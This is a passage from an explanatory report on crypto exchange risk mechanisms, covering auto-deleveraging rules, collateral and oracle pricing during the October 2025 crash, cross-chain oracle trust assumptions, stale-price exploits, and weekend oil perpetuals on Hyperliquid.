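If the traders in the table had bet on a rise, A would score 1.20 × 3 = 3.6 and B would score 1.05 × 8 = 8.4, so B would come first. The formula gives leverage much more weight than profit. Chitra also points out that splitting an account into equal parts leaves this score unchanged. But Campbell and colleagues show that a trader who splits an account unevenly, with most of the leverage in one part, can still keep the other part far enough down the queue to escape.

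They also tested their approach on the first wave of October 10, using simulated price moves to estimate how much the remaining accounts might later cost Hyperliquid. The expected loss was $538.3 million with the positions Hyperliquid actually closed, $532.2 million under a version of the leverage rule that accounts for offsetting positions, and $531.2 million under the best allocation they could compute. Hyperliquid achieved about a third of the possible reduction and the leverage rule about 90%. These figures imply that the whole possible reduction was only about $10 million, or 2% of the expected loss, so a better choice of which winners to close could not have made Hyperliquid much safer that evening.

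The best allocation also took about 32 hours to compute, too long for a crash in which two waves came ten seconds apart. The leverage rule took under four seconds, but it would have put 40% of the first wave's closures on a single account, whose trader might reasonably call that unfair. In the actual event, the largest account bore 11%.

### Solvency, fairness and revenue

Chitra studies how much profit ADL takes from winners, a separate question from whose positions it closes. Closing a winner's position at the market price takes away only future gains, while closing it at a worse price also transfers some existing profit to cover the losers' debts. On October 10 those debts came to about $100.1 million on Hyperliquid, and Chitra estimates that winners lost $45.0 million to $51.7 million more than was needed to cover them. The paper's much larger figure of $653.6 million also counts traders'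 own collateral, which exchanges return when they close a position.

The estimate of excess losses depends on when they are measured. Campbell and colleagues cite an analysis that found Hyperliquid had closed the winners' positions near the bottom of the market, so the closures turned out to be profitable. Traders whose positions were closed at 21:17 could be worse off a few seconds later but better off once prices had recovered.

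The fairest rule in Chitra's analysis takes the same percentage of profit from every winner. Suppose two traders have profits of $100 and $99, and the exchange needs $100. A queue can take everything from the first trader, leaving the two with $0 and $99. A proportional rule takes just over half from each, leaving $49.75 and $49.25. Chitra proves that, apart from limits on what any one account can lose, only the proportional rule has all three of these properties: it preserves the order of the winners, it gives the same result if a trader splits an account, and it takes the same percentages if all the sums double. Two smaller exchanges, Drift and Paradex, use a rule of this type.

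Chitra also presents an impossibility result, that no ADL rule can protect an exchange's solvency, its revenue and fairness to traders all at once. Part of the argument is that as the number of traders grows, total unpaid losses become far larger than the best trader's entire profit. If unpaid losses average $100 per trader, they total $100,000 with a thousand traders and $100 million with a million. The largest single profit may grow much more slowly, and in one of Chitra's examples it would only double.

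Because the example assigns all the losses to one trader, this result shows that a single winner cannot cover a large exchange's losses, not that every winner must lose everything. If total profits grow along with total losses, a proportional rule takes the same share from the best trader on a large exchange as on a small one.

Taking money from the most profitable traders can cover a shortfall fastest, but it may also reduce the exchange's revenue, because these traders tend to pay the most fees and may leave. By the end of November 2025, open interest on Hyperliquid was nearly 50% lower than before the crash, while Binance had recovered. Some traders blamed Hyperliquid's use of ADL, which is plausible, but traders could also have left for cheaper or newer exchanges. A larger insurance fund would ease the conflict between covering shortfalls and protecting revenue, but it would keep money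 idle for a crash that may not come for years.

### The price of USDe on Binance

Binance also had a problem with its customers' collateral. USDe is a token that its issuer, Ethena, tries to keep at a dollar by holding crypto and taking futures positions that offset changes in the crypto's price. Binance accepted USDe as collateral and valued it at the price on its own market. During the crash, that price fell to about 65 cents, while USDe stayed close to a dollar on Curve, a blockchain exchange with a deep market in the token.

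The collateral of a customer with 10,000 USDe would have fallen from $10,000 to $6,500. If their positions required at least $7,000 in collateral, Binance would have liquidated them even if the positions had lost no money. The depressed local price on Binance made sound accounts look insolvent, the reverse of the problem at Mango Markets, where an inflated local price had let a trader borrow too much.

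Binance paid about $283 million to customers who had used the tokens USDe, WBETH or BNSOL as collateral. The payments covered losses from the collapse in those tokens' prices on Binance, not ordinary losses from the crash. Binance also said it would set a minimum price for USDe and include the tokens' redemption value in the prices it used. A vault that takes over failed positions, like Hyperliquid's, would not have corrected the price of the collateral, although Garcia Seuma presents the reimbursement as the cost of lacking such a backstop.

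Days before the crash, Binance had announced that it would soon stop valuing WBETH and BNSOL at its own market prices. Some traders suspected that an attacker sold large amounts of USDe on Binance before the change took effect, to set off liquidations and profit from the fall.

The timing counts against the claim that this caused the crash. Binance says that the market reached its low between 21:20 and 21:21 UTC and that USDe's severe fall began after 21:36. That order of events favors Binance, but Hyperliquid's public records fit it. About 88% of the forced sales that reached Hyperliquid's order book after 20:50 came before 21:20, and the three main waves of ADL had begun by 21:18. A collapse in USDe after 21:36 could not have caused them. Garcia Seuma dates the start of a collateral "depeg" to 20:50, which would fit the claim better, but does not examine USDe's price. USDe could also have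 slipped slightly before its severe fall.

Somebody might still have taken advantage of a crash that was already under way, but a rush to raise cash in a market with few buyers could have produced the same price. Investigators would need Binance's records of who sold USDe and what other positions the sellers held to tell the two apart.

### When a token loses its peg

If Binance had valued USDe at a fixed dollar, its customers would have kept their positions. *When the Peg Breaks* (Li and Xu, 2026) compares fixed and market pricing in blockchain lending markets, where depositors supply money and borrowers put up tokens as collateral. When an oracle follows the market, borrowers risk liquidation whenever a token's price dips. Holding the value fixed prevents those liquidations but exposes depositors to losses if the token never recovers.

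USDC, a dollar stablecoin, fell to about 88 cents in March 2023 and soon returned to a dollar. The lending platform Aave used an oracle that followed the price down, so it liquidated borrowers near the bottom. Suppose a liquidator repaid $1,000 of a borrower's debt when the USDC collateral was priced at 88 cents, and received a 5% bonus. The liquidator would take 1,000 × 1.05 ÷ 0.88 = 1,193 USDC. Once the price recovered, the borrower would have given up collateral worth $1,193 to clear a $1,000 debt. Depositors were much better protected, as the liquidations left only about $300,000 of bad debt across the platform.

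In March 2026 someone used a compromised key to create unbacked units of another stablecoin, USR. Several lending markets went on valuing USR at a dollar after its market price had collapsed. People bought it cheaply, borrowed $9.07 million against it and had no reason to repay. Depositors in those markets lost $8.55 million, although many had never owned USR. Total losses were $88.5 million:

| Who lost money on USR | Loss |
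|---|---|
| People holding it outside lending markets and trading pools | $58.2 million |
| Borrowers who had pledged it | $21.1 million |
| Depositors who had lent other assets against it | $8.55 million |
| People who had lent USR itself | $0.30 million |
| Suppliers of trading pools | $0.30 million |

The fixed price protected borrowers from liquidation, but they still lost $21.1 million because they owned a token that had lost much of its value. The two cases don't show that one type of oracle costs less than the other, because the $300,000 for USDC counts only Aave's bad debt, not borrowers' losses, and because USDC recovered while USR did not.

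Li and Xu count $686.8 million in losses across 15 episodes between August 2023 and August 2026 in which lending markets valued a falling token above its market price. Depositors and other lenders bore 66% of the losses, and holders 27%. Li and Xu chose episodes in which the oracle price was too high, so the sample contains the worst results of fixed pricing and few of its successes. The total also leaves out losses that borrowers avoided because a fixed price did not follow a brief dip.

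A market-following oracle would have prevented most of the borrowing against USR, because nearly all of it came after the price had fallen. It cannot help when somebody pledges unbacked tokens before the market price falls. That happened in April 2026 with rsETH, a token representing staked ether, and cost depositors $195.3 million. Aave had capped the amount of rsETH it would accept, and the borrowing stopped within minutes of reaching the cap. Such a cap works with either type of oracle, and one on loans against Mango's own token would have worked too.

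Binance's new rules for USDe combine the two approaches by letting its price follow the market, but only down to the minimum. In another brief panic, that minimum would protect customers from needless liquidation. But if Ethena's reserves failed and USDe stayed below the minimum, Binance would be valuing collateral above its market price, and Binance or its other customers could bear the loss.

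## Prices from another chain or from a closed market

The lending markets that kept valuing USR at a dollar had chosen a fixed price. Other contracts use an old price by accident, because a newer one has not yet arrived from another blockchain or because the market that sets the price has closed for the weekend.

### A dispute's trip from Polygon to Ethereum

Polymarket runs on Polygon, a blockchain whose validators regularly record a summary of its transactions on Ethereum. UMA's voters decide disputes on Ethereum, so UMA uses a pair of programs, one on each chain, to send disputed questions to Ethereum and return the verdicts to Polygon.

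Disputes on Polygon reach Ethereum through checkpoints. Polygon's validators check a batch of blocks, sign a single hash that summarises them and submit it to Ethereum, according to Polygon's *Overview*. They do this about every 30 minutes. Once a checkpoint includes the dispute, anyone can submit a proof of this to Ethereum, which opens the vote. After the vote, somebody calls a public function, documented in UMA's *OracleRootTunnel*, to send the verdict back to Polygon. Polygon's validators deliver it within a few minutes.

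Different people could interfere at each step:

| Step | Who acts | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The challenge enters a Polygon block | The current block producer | Delay or omission |
| The checkpoint reaches Ethereum | Polygon's validators | Delay, or a forged record if enough of them sign it |
| Somebody proves that the dispute exists | Anyone | Delay, if nobody does it |
| UMA's token holders vote | Voters | Delay or a false verdict |
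| Somebody sends the verdict back | Anyone | Delay, if nobody does it |
| The verdict reaches Polygon | Polygon's validators | Delay, omission or forgery |

The steps open to anyone are the safest, because no single party can block them and the programs check what they receive. The validators are harder to guard against. Mhairi (2022), in *Register Polygon Oracle Root Tunnel*, names them as the only trusted third parties in the route, and ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Fx Portal Smart Contracts* (2022), an audit of the messaging programs, assumes that they will not censor transactions. If the validators forged a verdict, the stake behind UMA's vote would not protect Polymarket's traders, however large it was.

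The producers could also make a false answer final by leaving out a challenge for the whole challenge window. Polymarket's managed oracle reduces this risk because an answer stays open to challenge until an approved resolver settles it, even after the window ends, according to an OpenZeppelin audit (2026). The same audit covers a program that would let a council decide disputes before they reach UMA's voters. The voters could not overturn the council's answers, so if UMA adopted the program for Polymarket, the council would become another possible source of false verdicts.

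Under a 2025 upgrade that OpenZeppelin (2025) reviewed, the cross-chain message contains a hash of the question's text and the location of the original on Polygon, instead of the full text. Other software retrieves the text for voters, who can use the hash to check that nobody has altered it.

In 2022 ChainSecurity warned that a message that failed to be delivered on Polygon would be lost for good, but according to Polygon's current documentation, anyone can replay it.

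All this adds less than an hour to a dispute that usually takes four to six days. Even a serious fault on Polygon would often make little difference to such a dispute. On September 10, 2025, a software error raised the time Polygon needed to finalise a block from about five seconds to around 20 minutes, and Polygon took more than ten hours to restore normal service (Polygon, 2025). A perpetual futures position, however, could go from well collateralised to bankrupt in 20 minutes.

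### A price with three signatures

Pyth Network supplies prices to programs on many blockchains, and its messages have to arrive within seconds. According to Pyth Network's *How Pyth Pro Works*, firms called publishers send their prices to a service run by Douro Labs, which checks them and forwards them to five independently operated routers. Each router calculates the median for every asset and signs a hash covering all the results. A user collects the signatures and the price from a server called Hermes, then submits them to a contract on the destination chain. The contract accepts the price if at least three of the five signatures are valid.

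Hermes can withhold a price but cannot forge one, because it cannot produce the routers' signatures. The user can delay by not submitting anything, and a congested destination chain can delay the transaction. A dishonest publisher can send a false price, though the median limits its effect.

The number of signers has fallen, and three routers can now forge a price or stop the feed. Until August 26, 2026, a contract needed signatures from 13 of the 19 "guardians" who ran Wormhole, a messaging network between blockchains, so 13 dishonest guardians could forge a price and seven could stop the feed by refusing to sign.

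Having five independent routers also gives less protection than it might seem to, because they all work from the same stream of data. If Douro Labs' service drops or delays a publisher's price, every router will leave that price out and their signatures will still match.

### Regular updates and updates on request

Many oracles publish to the blockchain on their own schedule, an arrangement called a push feed. Chainlink's *UMA / USD* feed, for example, updates the price of UMA's token on Polygon when the price moves by 0.25% or when a set time passes without such a move. Any contract can read the latest figure immediately. The operator pays for every update, including those that nobody uses, and the figure can be slightly out of date even when the feed is working correctly.

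Pyth, by contrast, is generally a pull feed. Its users put prices on-chain themselves, according to the documentation of Linea, a blockchain. A single transaction can fetch a fresh price, submit it and trade on it. According to Sui, another blockchain, nobody keeps the on-chain price current between such transactions. A contract that reads the stored price without checking its age may get one from an hour ago. Even a contract that checks needs a well-chosen age limit, because a generous one lets traders choose the moment or the price that suits them.

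Old prices cost money wherever an exchange trades with its customers at the oracle's price. Suppose a pool of deposits takes the other side of every trade, and the oracle still gives a token's price as $10.00 after the market has moved to $10.20. A trader opens a long position on 10,000 tokens at $10.00 and closes it when the oracle catches up. The trader gains $2,000 from the pool's depositors, although the market did not move while the position was open.

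Fees offer some protection. If opening and closing the position each incur a 0.1% fee, the trader pays about $202 and keeps $1,798. If the oracle were never more than 0.25% behind, the gain would be at most $250 and the profit about $50. A slightly higher fee would eliminate that profit, but honest traders would have to pay it too.

An old price can also keep a bankrupt position open. Suppose another trader also buys 10,000 tokens at $10.00, with $5,000 of collateral, and the market falls to $9.40. The position has lost $6,000. If the oracle still reports $10.00, the exchange calculates no loss and does not liquidate the position, and the pool may have to cover the $1,000 that the collateral does not.

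### Levana's late prices

In December 2023, attackers took more than $1.1 million from Levana, a perpetual-futures exchange on the Osmosis blockchain. The Block, citing the exchange's own account, reported that the losses built up over 13 days and came to 10% of Levana's liquidity pools. Levana used Pyth's prices, which at the time passed through Wormhole's guardians before someone submitted them to Osmosis. Pyth Network's *Cross-chain* describes this route.

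The prices were genuine but out of date. Attackers congested Osmosis, and because of a bug in the chain's fee system, Levana's users and maintenance software generally offered fees too low to get their transactions through. Levana's integration with Pyth then allowed trades at stale prices. Levana's developers told ForkLog that Pyth itself had behaved as expected, which is plausible, because a correctly signed price can still be too old to trade on. Range's *Levana Security Incident In-Depth Analysis* ranks the incident among the most complex attacks on blockchains in Osmosis's family.

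Levana suspended new positions and changes to existing ones until it could install an update the following week. It planned to use newly distributed tokens and the fees it had collected during the attack to compensate the pools' depositors. The developers said existing positions were unaffected, so the loss fell on depositors, as in the example above.

An exchange can limit such losses by refusing new trades when its latest price is too old. Fulcrom Finance, a perpetual-futures exchange on the Cronos blockchain, took a similar approach on May 22, 2026, after Wormhole's guardians had stopped signing Pyth's prices. Pingoru's *Pyth Network incident* (2026) reproduces the notice from Pyth's status page. *Impact of Pyth Network Outage on Fulcrom Finance's Trading Operations* (Miller, 2026) reports that Fulcrom entered a restricted mode and advised customers not to open positions during the outage,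 which lasted more than four hours. This protects depositors from trades on old prices, but it doesn't help a customer who wants to close a losing position.

Limiting the age of prices does not protect against a false price that is fresh. The Block's *Ostium blames off-chain breach for $24 million exploit* reports that on July 15, 2026, an attacker with access to the off-chain systems of Ostium, another perpetual-futures exchange, submitted fraudulent Bitcoin prices and took $23.75 million from its vault. That was more than 20 times Levana's loss. Ostium said traders' collateral was safe and promised a recovery plan for the vault's depositors.

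### Why two venues can disagree

Traders buy Bitcoin where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, which keeps its price similar across exchanges. This is why Binance's price stayed close to Chainlink's in the study of Polymarket's five-minute contract.

Price gaps between event contracts can be larger and last longer. Suppose Yes costs 60 cents on one venue and No costs 37 cents on another. Buying both costs 97 cents and seems certain to return a dollar. Fees of half a cent on each token leave a profit of 2 cents. If the contracts have six months to run and the money could have earned 4% a year elsewhere, the buyer gives up about 1.9 cents of interest. That cancels almost all of the profit, so traders have little reason to close the gap.

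Moving money between chains adds to the cost. A withdrawal from Polygon to Ethereum through the official bridge has to wait for a checkpoint, so a trader who wants to act immediately needs to keep money on both venues, and some of it will sit idle.

The two contracts may also pay out differently, as they did after Cardi B's appearance at the Super Bowl. Someone who had bought Yes on Kalshi and No on Polymarket for 97 cents would have collected only 26 cents, all from Kalshi. The opposite pair would have paid $1.74. Even a 3% chance of that 71-cent loss costs 2.1 cents on average, which is more than the 2-cent profit in the example before counting interest. A lasting price gap may therefore reflect differences between the contracts rather than a slow market.

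### Oil on a Saturday

Oil poses a different problem because its main market closes at weekends. Futures on West Texas Intermediate (WTI), the main US grade of crude, stop trading for 49 hours from Friday evening, New York time, but Hyperliquid's perpetual future on WTI keeps trading.

Outside deployers run such contracts under a framework called HIP-3 and back them with a stake in HYPE, like the one planned for event contracts. The deployer, not Hyperliquid's validators, supplies the oracle price. During the week, a deployer can take this price from futures. At the weekend there is no futures price, so the perpetual's price comes from its traders' bids and offers.

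Traders base their offers on where they expect futures to reopen on Sunday evening. A trader who expects them to open at $73 has good reason to buy the perpetual at $71, which pushes its price towards $73. Traders who think $73 is too high can sell. The price settles where buying and selling pressure balance, and traders can compare their forecasts with the actual futures price when the market reopens.

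The deployer still needs a reference price for funding and liquidations, and each way of choosing one has drawbacks. Suppose futures closed at $70 and the perpetual now trades at $73. Keeping the reference at $70 protects traders from a brief jump in a thin market, but losing positions can go undetected until futures reopen on Sunday. Moving it to $73 catches the losses sooner, but a few large orders could then liquidate sound positions. As a compromise, the deployer could close a tenth of the gap each hour. If the perpetual stayed at $73, the reference would rise to $70.30 after one hour and about $72.76 after 24, so a jump that lasted a few minutes would have little effect. But the reference would still depend on the perpetual's own price, which it is supposed to check.

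### Thirty weekends

*Hyperliquid priced WTI while futures were shut* (Armani, 2026), written for the blockchain data company Dune, compared Hyperliquid's WTI perpetual with futures over 30 weekend closures. The war with Iran began during one of these closures and produced weekend news for months afterwards. The perpetual's weekend move explained about three quarters of the variation in where futures reopened. Over the 14 closures since May, it explained 95%.

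The typical miss was about one percentage point, so small moves told traders little:

| Oil's move over the weekend | Closures with over $100 million traded | Other closures | Times the perpetual had the direction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than one point | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| One point or less | 1 | 9 | 3 |

Armani's main result is that the perpetual got the direction right on all 20 large moves. Trading volume is a more practical guide to its reliability because volume is visible beforehand, while nobody can tell on Saturday how far oil will have moved by Sunday evening. Based on these counts, the perpetual got the direction right in at least 18 of the 19 busy weekends. That may overstate its accuracy above the $100 million threshold, since Armani found the volume pattern in the same 30 weekends.

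Coin tosses would predict the direction of all 20 moves about once in a million attempts, so the record is not luck. But beating a coin is a low standard, because anyone who heard that a war had started could have guessed that oil would rise. The size of the move is better evidence of skill. Over the closure of May 8, the perpetual rose 2.97% and futures reopened 2.90% higher. A trader could not have worked out the size of that rise from the headlines alone.

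Some of this agreement may exist because futures traders copied the perpetual. They could see its price all weekend, and if they used it to choose their first bids on Sunday, the two prices would match even if the perpetual had been wrong. Armani found that the perpetual tracked the opening price far more closely than the later settlement price. That fits copying, but it would also happen if both prices were right on Sunday and news moved the oil price afterwards.

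The largest miss came on the war's first weekend, when the perpetual rose 4.6% to about $70 but futures reopened at $75. By the close, futures had fallen back to $71. The perpetual's price was a poor forecast of the opening price, but it was a better estimate than the opening price of what oil was worth once trading had calmed down. An exchange that had marked positions at $75 would have liquidated some traders whose positions were sound at $71.

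Polymarket's odds were a weaker guide to oil. Its contract on whether traffic through the Strait of Hormuz would return to normal by the end of the year tended to fall when oil rose, with a daily correlation of about −0.4. Over the same 14 weekends since May, the odds correctly indicated the direction of oil's move 12 times but explained only 35% of the variation in the price at which futures reopened. The odds could be accurate and still predict oil's price poorly, because shipping is only one influence on it and the contract pays the same whether oil reopens at $71 or $75. Kalshi lists contracts at many price levels, from $51 to $96 in late August, so its prices, unlike a perpetual's single price, can show how likely traders think each range is.

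The perpetual's usefulness depends on people continuing to trade it. Weekend volume reached $956 million in April but was only $37 million over the closure of August 21. Orders under $100,000 still did not move the price. The price impact of larger weekend orders rose from 0.23 to 3.19 hundredths of a percent between April and August, or from about $23 to $319 on a $1 million order. That is still small beside a typical forecasting error of 1%, or $10,000 on the same order. Large orders fell from 1,953 to 478 a month, so fewer traders were risking large sums on their views.

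Some of the traders best placed to correct a wrong price can't take part because Hyperliquid blocks US users. In late August, the Hyperliquid Policy Center and trade[XYZ], a firm that runs HIP-3 markets, asked the CFTC to allow energy perpetuals in the US, but the agency had not approved them by early September.

Hyperliquid's perpetual on Brent, the main international grade of crude, did much worse. Armani reports that it moved about three times as far as Brent futures over the same weekends. It traded $36 billion between March and the end of August, against $74 billion for WTI. Funding payments on the two perpetuals were almost identical, so they do not explain the difference. If the exaggeration were constant, a forecaster could divide the perpetual's move by three, but that would not protect a leveraged trader. Collateral worth 5% of the position would cover a 2% loss. But if the exchange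 marked the position to a perpetual that had moved 6% against the trader, it would liquidate the trader on Saturday, before futures reopened.
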